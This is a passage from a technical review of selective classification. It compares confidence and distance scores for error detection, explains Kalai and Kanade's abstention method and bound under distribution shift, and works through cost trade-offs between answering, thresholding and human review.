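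| Score | Error-detection AUROC | Errors in the most trusted 5,000 | Errors in the most trusted 9,000 | Coverage, 500 calibration images | Coverage, 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.923 | 8 | 283 | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 | None | 62.0% |
| Top-class probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 | 80.6% | 84.8% |
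| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding distance lowered the AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049. The effect was greatest among the most trusted decisions, where errors rose from 8 to 34. At 90% coverage there was almost no difference.

Distance does contain some information, since errors had larger distances on average (0.71 against 0.56). The study's untested explanation is that the regression combined the signals on an unsuitable scale. Most correct decisions have top-class probabilities very close to 1. A drop from 0.9999 to 0.99 multiplies the stated chance of error by 100, but it is only 0.13 standard deviations on the regression's scale, so a small, meaningless difference in distance can outweigh it. The same problem could arise when combining distance with predictive variance, and using ranks or logarithms might avoid it.

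This result comes from one network, one training run and a simple distance. CIFAR-10 may also be an unfavourable test, as it is the dataset on which Rabanser and Papernot's error predictor added little. *ShiftGuard* includes no experiments on shifted data, where a distance should be most useful. Evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Comparing new inputs with the training data flagged nearly all extrapolated points in the engineering benchmark, but the cough detector's distance threshold did not carry over to the test data.

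(Adversarial training, the usual remedy for deliberate attacks, limits how far an attacker can move the entropy but has no proven benefit for variance.)

### Abstaining with the help of unlabelled inputs

According to *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, most abstention methods assume that new data have the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and Kanade (2021) drop this assumption in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. Their method uses a whole batch of new, unlabelled inputs to choose which ones to answer.

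It starts with a known family of classifiers and assumes that one of them gives the true label of every input. Let $V$ be the set of classifiers in the family that make no errors on the training data, and $h$ the one the system uses. If an error costs 1, abstaining costs $\alpha$, and the system abstains on input $x_i$ with probability $a_i$, the average cost on $n$ new inputs if the truth is $g$ is

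$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(a_i\alpha+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf 1\{g(x_i)\neq h(x_i)\}\Bigr).$$

For each choice of abstentions, the method finds the $g$ in $V$ with the highest loss. It then chooses the abstentions that minimize this highest loss. The calculation requires no new labels.

A system can sometimes abstain less by considering the batch as a whole. Suppose the family contains every rule that marks at most one item as faulty, and no training item was faulty. Any new item could be the faulty one, so a system that abstained wherever members of $V$ disagree would answer nothing. If it instead answered "not faulty" for every item in a batch of 100, at most one answer would be wrong. Its average loss would be at most 0.01, compared with 0.2 for abstaining on everything with $\alpha=0.2$.

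Kalai and Kanade prove that for two classes the expected cost is at most

$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n},$$

where $n$ is also the number of training examples. The total variation distance between the training distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$ runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The VC dimension $d$ measures the family's flexibility, as the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If 10% of the new inputs fall in a region missing from otherwise representative training data, with $\alpha=0.2$, $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.050. The first part is what it would cost to abstain on exactly the unfamiliar inputs, even though nobody told the system which ones they were.

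A similar guarantee covers an attacker who replaces some of the inputs. The first term is then $\alpha$ times the share replaced.

This is the strongest guarantee for abstention under shift discussed so far, but its assumptions are demanding. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, so the guarantee offers no protection when customers' tastes change or a sensor drifts. The labels must contain no noise, and the true rule must belong to the family. For a deep network, $d$ is generally so large that the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless. The algorithm also needs a routine that finds the best-fitting classifier in the family, which is computationally hard even for some simple families. For linear regression, Kalai and Kanade give a fully efficient version with a weaker bound. They report no experiments, so the method is not ready to replace a variance threshold.

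### What to do when no score works

Suppose a person or fallback system can take any case at a cost of $\alpha$ relative to the cost of an error. This should include the fallback's own mistakes. If reviewing a case costs 0.05 and reviewers are wrong on 5% of cases, $\alpha$ is 0.10. Let $e$ be the model's error rate. If the score carries no information, the error rate among answered cases is also $e$, so answering a share $c$ costs

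$$ce+(1-c)\alpha=\alpha+c\,(e-\alpha)$$

per case. This is a straight line in $c$, so the cheapest choice is always at one end. The system should answer everything if $e<\alpha$ and abstain on everything if $e>\alpha$. With an error rate of 20% and the earlier threshold that answers 84.1% of inputs, the costs are:

| Cost of abstaining | Answer everything | Use the threshold | Abstain on everything |
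|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In neither row is the threshold the cheapest option. A deployer who keeps it because it feels cautious is paying for random withholding.

When no score separates correct from incorrect decisions, improving the base model is the only way to make the automated answers more accurate. Raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% achieves 90% without abstaining on any input. The original model could reach 90% by abstaining only if the threshold kept correct decisions at 2.25 times the rate of incorrect ones. In the CIFAR-100 table, replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 reduced the gap more than any change of score did. A better model still needs a new test for overlap because its remaining errors may be harder to detect, as with the self-consistent errors of larger language models.

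Overlap can also be large in some conditions and small in others. The next table applies the same costs to three conditions from the previous section's pre-deployment test, with $\alpha=0.3$ and the threshold unchanged.

| Condition | Answer everything | Use the threshold | Send everything to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Moderate shift | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Severe shift | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

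The threshold is clearly worthwhile on clean inputs and barely so under the moderate shift. Under the severe shift, it leads to a much higher loss than sending every case to a person. If a fifth of the inputs come from the severe shift and the rest are clean, using the threshold on all of them gives a loss of 0.21 per case. Sending all the severe-shift inputs to people instead lowers this to 0.17.

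In a small test on language models, Rabanser and Papernot found that top-class probability ranked Gemma 3 4B's answers to MMLU exam questions much better when the questions were easy than when they were noisy. The excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ranking has an excess area of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so the excess area on the noisiest quarter was at least 86% of what a random ranking would give.

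To send every case from a bad condition to people, the operator has to recognise the condition without using the failed score. This is simple when the condition is a scanner model, a hospital or a type of request, because the system can record it before the model runs. It is much harder for the MMLU questions, because Rabanser and Papernot sorted them by how well people and language models agreed on the answers, and nobody has that information for a new question. If the operator can't tell good conditions from bad ones, the cost comparison has to use the mixture of conditions that will occur in use.

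In conditions that nobody has tested, the cautious default is not to use the model until labelled data are available. If the error rate exceeds $\alpha$ in every condition and no score separates the errors from the correct decisions, the deployer is better off without automated decisions.

The conditions under which a model abstains may coincide with particular groups of people, who would then wait longer or face more scrutiny. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstention shouldn't become an excuse for failing to collect representative data. Sending the abstained cases to human reviewers at least produces labels, which the engineer can use to retrain the model and test the condition again.
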